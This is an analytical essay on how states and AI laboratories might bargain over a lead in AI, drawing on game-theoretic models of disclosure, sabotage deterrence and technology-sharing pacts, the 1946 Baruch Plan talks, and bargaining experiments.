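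The history of the atomic bomb suggests that openness can become more dangerous as a race goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. With success so uncertain, American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast roughly when it would have a bomb, and it then spent heavily and worried less about safety. It ran the first nuclear test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that such a weapon might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, rivals would do better to compare capabilities early, before a small lead looks likely to win the race.

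The model assumes that both states know m, but in practice they may disagree about it, just as they may disagree about how fast an AI lead compounds. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state that believes m is low might still cut corners if it thinks its rival believes m is high. Two governments could therefore agree on the size of the gap and still race recklessly, because each thinks the other believes m is high.

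Neither model includes bargaining between the rivals, which could change the effect of bad news. Suppose an inspection shows that two rivals are almost level, and that this raises the chance that racing destroys everything from 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula given earlier, the largest difference in estimates at which a deal is still possible rises from 0.11 to 0.43. The inspection therefore makes a deal easier to reach, but it also makes a failed negotiation more dangerous. The two sides would do well to agree on how they will negotiate before they let the inspectors in.

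### Warnings that speed up a rival

A laboratory can also reveal its progress by warning people about a danger. In Ding's model of such warnings, a laboratory that has evidence of a danger is advanced with probability q. A rival gains from accelerating its research only if the probability that the laboratory is advanced is at least u.

If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses K_H and a less advanced one loses a smaller amount, K_L. Publishing a warning is worth b to either laboratory, partly because it lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the laboratory too. Preparing the warning reduces the laboratory's payoff by a random amount between 0 and C. If the rival accelerates with probability x after a warning, an advanced laboratory publishes with probability (b − K_H·x)/C and a less advanced one with probability (b − K_L·x)/C.

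Suppose q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1, b = 1.4 and C = 5. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds would publish equally often. A warning would then come from an advanced laboratory 60% of the time, and the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, advanced laboratories would stay silent, because they would lose 2 to gain 1.4. Warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. The outcome lies in between:

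b† = K_H + (1 − q)·u·(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 2.8

x = b/b† = 0.5

b† is the value of publishing at which the rival would always accelerate. When b is half of b†, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 8% of the time and other laboratories 18%, so 40% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which is just enough to make the rival indifferent between accelerating and waiting.

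The table shows what happens if a subsidy raises the value of publishing to 2.1, or if laboratories can instead report confidentially to people who can fix the problem. A confidential report is worth 1.2 in this example because it reaches fewer of those people than publishing does.

| | No change | Subsidy | Confidential option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report | 8% | 12% | 24% |
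| Other laboratories that report | 18% | 27% | 26% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning | 50% | 75% | 10% |

In all three columns, 40% of public warnings come from advanced laboratories. Someone who studied only the published warnings would see no change in who sent them, even though the subsidy had made each warning more likely to speed up the race.

Confidential reporting works well for safety but not for bargaining, because the lagging side can't revise its estimate of the lead using reports it never sees. A joint inspectorate would have to choose between protecting the laboratories that confide in it and informing the negotiating governments.

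Ding proves that even a public warning makes everyone safer overall if the laboratory's only reward for publishing it is a lower risk of an accident that would also harm the laboratory. The laboratory bears the cost of preparing the warning and the risk of provoking its rival, so it publishes only if the warning prevents more accidents than it causes. This is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory also gains publicity or a subsidy.

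Ding opens with the example of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The announcement came with Project Glasswing, an effort to help defenders fix the flaws the model had found. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own programme that gives trusted users access to cybersecurity tools.

This is weak evidence that the warning sped up a rival. OpenAI had been running its programme since February, and giving more defenders access to existing tools is not the same as starting a new training run. Ding notes that we can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published summaries of the model's benchmark results, so OpenAI didn't need to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning. Comparing OpenAI's training and release plans dated before 7 April with what it did afterwards would provide much better evidence.

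OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem is a clearer case of a laboratory responding to news of a rival's progress. But it followed a rumour about mathematics, so it doesn't show how laboratories respond to safety warnings.

News of progress can also discourage a rival. Ding cites two other models of this effect, both from 2026. Kocourek and Kováč work out when announcing a breakthrough makes a competitor give up. In Shao and colleagues' model, a milestone encourages a competitor by showing that a technology is feasible, but also discourages it by showing that the leader is further ahead. Firms disclose a milestone when the discouragement is stronger than the encouragement.

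The models differ mainly in whether the laggard can still catch up. Ding assumes it can, and notes that the effect would reverse if the lead were insurmountable. In an AI race, the laggard's response would therefore depend on how fast it thought leads compound. It would probably try harder if it expected the lead to fade, but might give up if it expected the lead to grow. In the second case, a state could instead take preventive action against the leader, an option that these models of competing firms leave out.

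### When proof of a lead invites an attack

A laggard that can't catch up might try to destroy the lead. Suppose sabotage would leave the two sides level but make each lose 25. The laggard would then expect 25 from an attack (half of 100, less 25). As before, each side loses 10 by racing on without a deal. If the leader is strong, with decisiveness of 0.9, the laggard expects nothing from racing on and prefers to attack, but if the leader is weak, with decisiveness of 0.5, the laggard expects 40 and waits.

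| Laggard's initial belief that the leader is strong | What it expects from racing on | Chance of attack without disclosure | Chance of attack with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 27 | 0% | 33% |
| 1/2 | 20 | 100% | 50% |

Disclosure makes a weak leader less likely to be attacked and a strong leader more likely to be. Overall, it lowers the chance of an attack if the laggard was already suspicious enough to attack, and raises it if the laggard was prepared to wait. The table may overstate the benefit of disclosure, because it assumes a weak leader can prove its weakness, which is much harder than proving strength.

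A strong leader and a laggard would both prefer a deal to sabotage. Each expects 25 from an attack, so they could agree on any terms that gave the laggard between 25 and 75. The proof has solved the information problem, but the two sides now face a commitment problem, because the leader would have to keep its promises after it had become dominant, when nobody could force it to. Suppose the leader can hand over only 15 up front, in money and chips, and promises the rest. The laggard counts the promise as worthless and attacks, since 15 is less than the 25 it expects from attacking.

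The political scientist Robert Powell made the general argument in 2006 that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if neither side has any secrets, because the declining side may need more compensation than the rising side can provide before the shift happens.

A handoff could solve this problem, since a leader that gives up control early enough never becomes dominant. But a laggard that has seen proof of the lead may attack if the transfer takes too long. The leader also worries that, once it gives up control, the new body will give it worse terms than they agreed. The two sides could reduce both dangers by placing some of the leader's chips under joint control before the inspection and transferring the rest in stages soon after.

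Debs and Monteiro's finding that visible military investments keep the peace is compatible with this, because the threat of attack deters an investment only if the other side can see it before it pays off. A demonstration of a finished model comes too late, so early warning would have to come from watching data centres being built.

Debs and Monteiro also distinguish shifts in power caused by military investment from those caused by economic growth. AI combines the two, because data centres with military uses also serve ordinary customers. A laggard that threatened to attack them would be demanding that the leader give up a large commercial industry as well as a possible weapon.

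### What nuclear programmes suggest

Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest thing to a record of how states respond to a rival nearing a decisive capability. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state trying to build nuclear weapons while another watches with imperfect information. If the two can't reach a deal, the observer waits until success seems imminent before attacking. It sometimes misses real progress and sometimes attacks a programme that was further from success than it thought.

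Bas and Coe tested the model on 219 cases. Preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of cases where observers thought success was less than four years away, compared with 1.9% of the others, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. Observers were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when they thought success was near. This supports the idea that evidence of a rival's progress invites preventive action, although attacks were uncommon even when success seemed near.

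Better monitoring can also make a nuclear programme more likely to succeed. The same article explains that an observer who sees little progress may relax, and the programme may then succeed before the observer looks again. Similarly, an AI laggard reassured by an inspection in January might stop worrying until summer, by which time a fast-compounding lead could be too large to close.

Bas and Coe also find that states are most likely to reach a deal to stop a nuclear programme when it is rudimentary or when the other side thinks it is close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, but the threat of immediate conflict helps enforce them. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one. An earlier version of this work, in Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), suggests that some states pursue nuclear weapons as much for a better deal as for the weapons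 themselves.

An AI leader could reason the same way. If its lead is growing and it expects better terms next year, it has reason to refuse a handoff now and prove its strength later. But proving its strength might provoke an attack instead of a better offer. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because the attacker usually had much less to fear from retaliation than the United States and China would have to fear from each other.

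A laggard can also respond with limited containment instead of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether the rising state's goals conflict with its own. Limited containment gives a hostile rising state less to gain by pretending to be friendly, so the declining state has more reason to trust cooperation as a sign of friendly intent. In the model, such signals can prevent war even when the shift in power is large, and preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that the two states' goals are incompatible. An AI leader that proves its strength might therefore make itself safer by also giving evidence of how it intends to use that strength, though such evidence is harder to check than a test score.

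### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They describe a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, and they compare it to nuclear deterrence. If MAIM worked, no state would try for a decisive lead, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project first.

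In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. People who favour a race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states. If rivals believe this too, they have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

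Katzke and Futerman see three situations in which a state could race without a serious risk of a preventive war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, it might keep the project secret, or its rivals might think they could win. Verified proof of a large, growing lead would rule out all three. Proof that the race was close would leave rivals some hope of winning, but in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both sides cut corners on safety most when the race is close. A lead large enough to make the race safer may therefore also be large enough to provoke an attack.

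Critics of sabotage as a deterrent doubt that states could see enough of a rival's AI progress to use it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that the United States and China would each have to observe the other's progress to know when to intervene. A state that saw too little might act too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. If dangerous capabilities require large training runs, those runs could be fairly easy to find and disrupt, but a copy of the model weights could survive the loss of a data centre.

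*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says deterrence would also require clear limits that states could monitor and had communicated to each other. The state making the threat would need the ability and the will to carry it out, and the other state would have to respond to incentives as expected. The report also questions whether governments could develop methods of sabotage quickly enough and use them repeatedly.

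Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable geopolitical advantage. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone has designed a system around it, and they favour measures to stabilise the situation. Their argument is a good reason to take the threat seriously, but it doesn't answer the objection that states may misjudge when to act.

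Disagreement about decisiveness makes such misjudgements more likely. In the sabotage example, the laggard prefers to attack if it puts decisiveness above 0.65. Suppose the laggard puts it at 0.9, but the leader puts it at 0.6. At 0.6, the laggard would get 30 by waiting and 25 by attacking, so the leader doesn't expect an attack. But the laggard expects to get nothing by waiting, so it attacks. As earlier examples showed, a laggard that overestimates how decisive the lead is is easier to bargain with, but it is also more likely to attack unexpectedly.

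### Sharing technology instead

The two sides might avoid a race without a handoff of control if the leader shared some of its technology. *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager, proposes a pact in which the laggard gives up the most powerful kind of AI and receives some of the leader's other discoveries in return. The pact is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The treaty is not the only reason, since alliances also discouraged countries from building them.

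In Stafford and Trager's model, both states can do research that brings immediate benefits and might eventually lead to transformative AI. Research also occasionally causes accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both go back to racing.

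Sharing technology can keep a laggard out of the race where paying it would fail. A laggard that accepted money would soon fall so far behind that the leader had no reason to keep paying. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honor the deal. The pact can also survive imperfect monitoring, because a laggard that cheated on a small scale would pose little threat.

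When the stakes are high and ordinary AI research is fairly valuable in itself, the pact works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager give a numerical example in which each discovery counts as one step:

| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Willing to share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 steps | Willing to share | Willing to stop | Pact |
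| 3 steps or more | Prefers to race | Willing to stop | Race |

A laggard one step behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader three steps ahead sees no reason to help its rival because it is confident of winning. If ordinary AI research is worth less, very large gaps can also be safe, because a distant laggard may give up on its own or the leader may share its technology to avoid accidents.

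Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) also find that a large gap can make a leader unwilling to share. In their model, two countries divide their resources between producing goods and arming themselves. The leader has reason to block a technology transfer if the gap is large, output is not very secure, and the laggard has limited ability to absorb advanced technology. This is a practical worry for AI because it has both civilian and military uses, and an AI model shared for scientific research could also help the laggard write better code for its next model.

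A technology-sharing pact requires the leader to give up less than a handoff does, because the leader keeps control. But the laggard must make a large concession by accepting that its rival will reach transformative AI first. A laggard that expects the leader to use that AI to dominate it would have little reason to agree, however much technology it received in the meantime.

The pact also depends on both sides knowing the size of the gap, as they do in Stafford and Trager's main model. Suppose the true gap in their example is two steps, but the leader thinks it is three and the laggard thinks it is one. The leader refuses to share and the laggard refuses to stop, so they race even though a pact would suit them both. An accurate measurement would make the pact possible. But if the true gap is three steps and both think it is two, an accurate measurement would give the leader a reason to refuse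 a pact it would otherwise have signed.

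## Evidence from the 1946 atomic talks and bargaining experiments

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority. The offer is probably the closest historical parallel to a handoff of AI control. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later, much sooner than most American experts had expected.

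### What the United States offered

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer on 14 June 1946 to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of 12 countries. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

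The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. Once a system of control was working, with punishments for violators, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge of how to make them. Baruch wanted the authority's charter to fix the stages but proposed no dates. An earlier State Department study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, had also left the timing open. An excerpt published by the Nuclear Museum shows that the United States could have kept making bombs after the new agency started work.

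In return, the United States would mainly get safety from other countries' bombs, and it would also keep some advantages for a while. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Acheson-Lilienthal report reassured Americans that all the working plants would be on US soil during the transition and that American engineers would still have experience nobody else had.

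The Soviet Union had much less to bargain with. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that it had "only two cards", American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Under the plan, it would disclose this information at the start, and the United States could still back out afterwards. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this a hidden American veto.

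Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch with a proposal that reversed the order.

| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey of uranium and thorium | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Disposed of once controls work, with no date | Destroyed within three months |
| Inspection | Free access for the authority's staff | A committee to study how to ensure compliance |
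| Punishment | Agreed international penalties | Penalties under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | No veto over punishing violators | Veto stays |

Neither side moved far. In August, Gromyko said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and objected to being told to accept the American plan or have no treaty, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. By November, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worried that his side seemed to oppose any control at all. He cabled Stalin for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes the cables but cautions that neither man necessarily thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

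On 30 December ten members of the commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan did not advance because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The council sent the matter back to the commission, which reported in May 1948 that it was deadlocked. The UN suspended the talks in November 1949.

### What each side believed about the lead

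Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American predictions of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) quotes the intelligence reports. The table converts their figures into dates. General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, and the scientists in the table had all worked on it or on related research.

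| Date of estimate | Who made it | When they expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, to Congress | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 1960 to 1965, if built in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | US intelligence | 1950 to 1953 |
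| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953 |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these reports. According to War on the Rocks, President Truman had thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

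People with more access to secrets tended to make worse predictions. Groves knew that the United States and its partners had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Gordin thinks he was right about what would slow the Soviet Union down. But he missed that Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. Groves also knew more than most about Soviet spying but doesn't seem to have allowed for it.

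Some of the apparent agreement among the forecasters was also misleading. Many said "five years", but they could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a stock of bombs, and some kept saying it as time passed. Predictions also tended to match the interests of the people making them. The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which had reason to fear becoming obsolete, expected it later.

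American analysts had good evidence that their estimates were wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which implied that the Soviet Union didn't have nearly enough uranium ore. They concluded that the programme must be going badly, and by December they had moved their estimate to a later date. Sharing the Bitterfeld reports with more people would not have helped much if they had trusted the same surveys.

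Soviet leaders were better informed. They knew the state of their own programme, which Stalin had made a crash effort in August 1945, and they had agents inside the American one. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Soviet scientists had documents detailed enough to let them test a copy of the Nagasaki bomb in 1949. The United States had also helped by publishing an official account of the Manhattan Project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Groves had supported publication to justify the project's cost and to define what could be made public. He wrongly believed the account would be of little use to the Soviet Union.

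Stalin did not necessarily know the date in advance. In 1946 his scientists were still struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. According to a history that Wu quotes, the Soviet leaders knew they could build a bomb in three or four years, but there is much less evidence of their private beliefs than of the Americans'.

In public, Soviet leaders played down the American lead. Molotov told the UN in October 1946 that one side's atomic bombs might be met by "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" from the other. In November 1947 he said that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to be a secret. This fairly described what Soviet spies had learned, but the Soviet Union was still almost two years from a test. American analysts had no reason to believe him, and the following month they made their longest official estimate yet of how long a Soviet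 bomb would take.

The Soviet Union kept quiet after testing its first bomb, and Truman announced the test. Gordin attributes both the earlier boasting and this silence to fear of an American attack. Before the test, claiming to have the bomb might deter an attack, but afterwards, news of the test might provoke one before the Soviet Union had built up a stockpile.

### Did disagreement over the lead cause the failure?

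If the 1946 talks failed because the two sides disagreed about how decisive the American atomic lead was, Americans who expected a long monopoly should have demanded more than those who expected a short one, and a deal should have become easier once both sides knew the truth.

The first prediction has some support. In 1944 the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They favoured sharing scientific information and international inspections. Groves, who told the Senate that a Soviet bomb was probably 15 to 20 years away, opposed international control. Wu thinks mistaken estimates encouraged the United States to believe it could get control on its own terms. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that many policymakers were sure they would keep the monopoly for years and then stay ahead in any arms race.

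But Groves also thought the United States could give up the bomb only if war were outlawed, which he didn't expect. He would probably have opposed the plan even if he had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949. Like the Air Force and the Navy, he may have found it easy to believe an estimate that suited his views.

How much the disagreement mattered depends on whose estimate guided American policy. Suppose that each expected year of monopoly adds 4 units to the terms the United States will insist on. An American negotiator who expects 20 years would then demand 64 units more than a Soviet negotiator who expects four years thinks reasonable. An American who expects five years would demand only 4 more. If the two sides would lose a combined 20 units without a deal, they could settle with a gap of 4 but not with a gap of 64. During the talks in October 1946, American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb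 in four to seven years, which is much closer to the five-year estimate than to the 20-year one. In his own speech, Baruch spoke only of "several years".

A small disagreement could still have blocked a deal, because neither government thought an arms race would hurt it much. Most American policymakers were looking no more than about a decade ahead. Stalin doesn't seem to have feared an arms race, and thought he could catch up or offset the bomb with larger conventional forces. If the two sides expected to lose a combined 5 from an arms race instead of 20, a two-year disagreement would have blocked a deal.

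The second prediction fails. The test in August 1949 settled the argument about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb, but the UN suspended the talks less than three months later and the United States went on to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. This is only weak evidence about 1946, because by 1949 the United States no longer had a monopoly to hand over and relations had become much worse after the Berlin blockade. A fairer test would have been for American officials to learn in the summer of 1946 how far the Soviet programme had got. Wu thinks they might then have tried a different approach.

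### Promises, inspection and the veto

For most of the talks, the two sides argued about who had to act first, as one would expect if the main problem was that neither could trust the other's promises. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its troops home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world was unable to arm. Soviet delegates asked how they could be sure that the United States would ever destroy its bombs, and *Pravda* asked why it could go on making them for most of the transition. About two weeks after Gromyko's speech, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

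Both sides would have had these fears even if they had judged the size of the lead correctly. If they had known that the first Soviet test would come in August 1949, the United States would still have worried about giving up its bombs too early, and the Soviet Union would still have worried about ending its programme in return for a promise.

However, a mistake about the lead could make it harder to agree on the order of steps. An American who expected no Soviet bomb before 1960 might think that the Soviet Union would lose nothing in a five-year transition. A Soviet official who expected a bomb by 1950 would see the same transition as giving up a nearly finished weapon while the United States kept its own. Zaidi and Dafoe argue more generally that stages are hard to balance when the two sides disagree about their relative power.

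The Acheson-Lilienthal report offered a partial answer to the problem of promises. It proposed spreading the authority's reactors and plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The report estimated that a country that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give the others time to respond. Baruch kept the idea of spreading the plants but thought the warning might be as short as three months. Spreading the plants would also have given the Soviet Union little protection in the early stages, when the plants and bombs would all still be American.

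Inspection was a separate obstacle. Stalin opposed letting in foreign inspectors, who could have found the sites that an American attack would need to hit. American officials knew so little about the Soviet programme that they could hardly have relied on a treaty without inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the United States enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. Stalin did approve inspection bodies in November 1946, but this committed him to very little, since they would have worked within a system where he had a veto.

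Negotiators argued at length about the veto, but it was probably the least important issue. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to block its own punishment, because a violator might have a bomb before the Security Council had finished debating. But the only serious punishment for a great power was war, and other countries could go to war whatever the council decided. Acheson, Wallace and the commentator Walter Lippmann all made some version of this criticism. Dropping the demand would not have brought the two sides close to a deal, because they would still have disagreed about when the United States would give up its bombs and who could inspect what.

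Historians agree on many of these causes but differ about whether the talks could have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think better-informed policy would probably have made no difference, and that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Carnegie Endowment (2005) stresses Stalin's refusal to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or a plan that might have locked in the American lead. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

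Wu puts more of the blame on American policy. The officials who drafted the plan focused on whether it would work technically and gave little thought to whether the Soviet Union could accept it. Wu also cites one historian who suggests that Stalin might have given way on inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence, though nobody can prove this.

Zaidi and Dafoe have the stronger case about the outcome, because Stalin had committed to a crash programme ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. But Wu's point about the estimates helps explain why the American offer was so unattractive. A government that expected to lose its monopoly in three years would have had more reason to make a better offer before then.

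### How far the atomic case applies to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing conclusions from the outcome of a single case, since one large shock could have changed that outcome. The episode is better evidence of how people behave when bargaining over a lead. It shows that a leader can badly misjudge its rival despite having the best access to secrets, and that a rival can have good reasons to boast one year and keep quiet the next.

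A handoff of AI looks harder in some ways than the atomic handoff discussed in 1946. Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments owned the atomic programmes. Software is harder to detect than uranium mines and bomb tests. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

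Other differences from the 1946 talks make an agreement on AI look easier to reach. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers had more in common and better information.

Forecasting is probably harder for AI. American analysts in the 1940s had one rival to watch and knew exactly what it was trying to build, because the United States had already built it. A single Soviet test showed everyone that the monopoly was over. No comparable event would show that a lead in AI had become decisive, at least not before it was too late to bargain.

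### Bargaining in the laboratory

Secrecy, distrust and fear of inspectors were all present in the 1946 talks, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, but experimenters can change one factor at a time.

Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), in *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, asked pairs of people to divide a sum of money when only one of them knew how large it was. If they couldn't agree, they got nothing. The uninformed player had to choose between a safe, modest demand and a risky, large one, like the laggard that doesn't know whether the leader is strong. Talks failed more often in the games where theory predicted that the large demand would be worth the risk. Because the hidden information was the size of the sum and not either side's strength, the experiment tests the temptation to gamble but not whether people can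 judge a rival's power.

Sharing secret information doesn't always end a disagreement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the same file from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. The students bargained over a settlement, and if they failed, a judge's decision set the payment and both sides lost money in legal costs. When the students knew which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they found out only afterwards.

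The students who knew their side from the start also disagreed more about what the judge would award. They read the same facts in their own favour, much as the Air Force and the Navy seem to have done with the Soviet bomb. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced failures to settle from 35% to 4%. Similarly, a leader and a laggard could each have their own analysts argue the other side's view of the lead before talks begin. This would be much cheaper than an inspection, but it might not work on officials whose careers depend on the answer.

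*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested the commitment problem by having players repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. A greater chance of further rounds led to more wasteful outcomes, even though one might expect people to cooperate more when they are likely to meet again. With more rounds to come, a player who was about to become weaker had more to lose, and the other player couldn't make a binding promise to be generous later. For a handoff, this suggests that a long relationship with the new body won't reassure a leader that expects to be weak for most of it.

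These results support both explanations for failed bargains, but they can't show which matters more. The experiments used different games and stakes, so their failure rates aren't comparable. A better test would use one game and vary both whether players know each other's strength and whether they can make binding promises.

Even so, bargaining experiments would be weak evidence of how often a real handoff would fail. Students bargain alone for small sums and finish in less than an hour, while governments have advisers, spies, months to think and far more to lose. The players in most of these games also know the odds, because an experimenter can tell them, for example, that there is a 50% chance the prize is large. Nobody can tell two governments the chance that an AI lead will become decisive.
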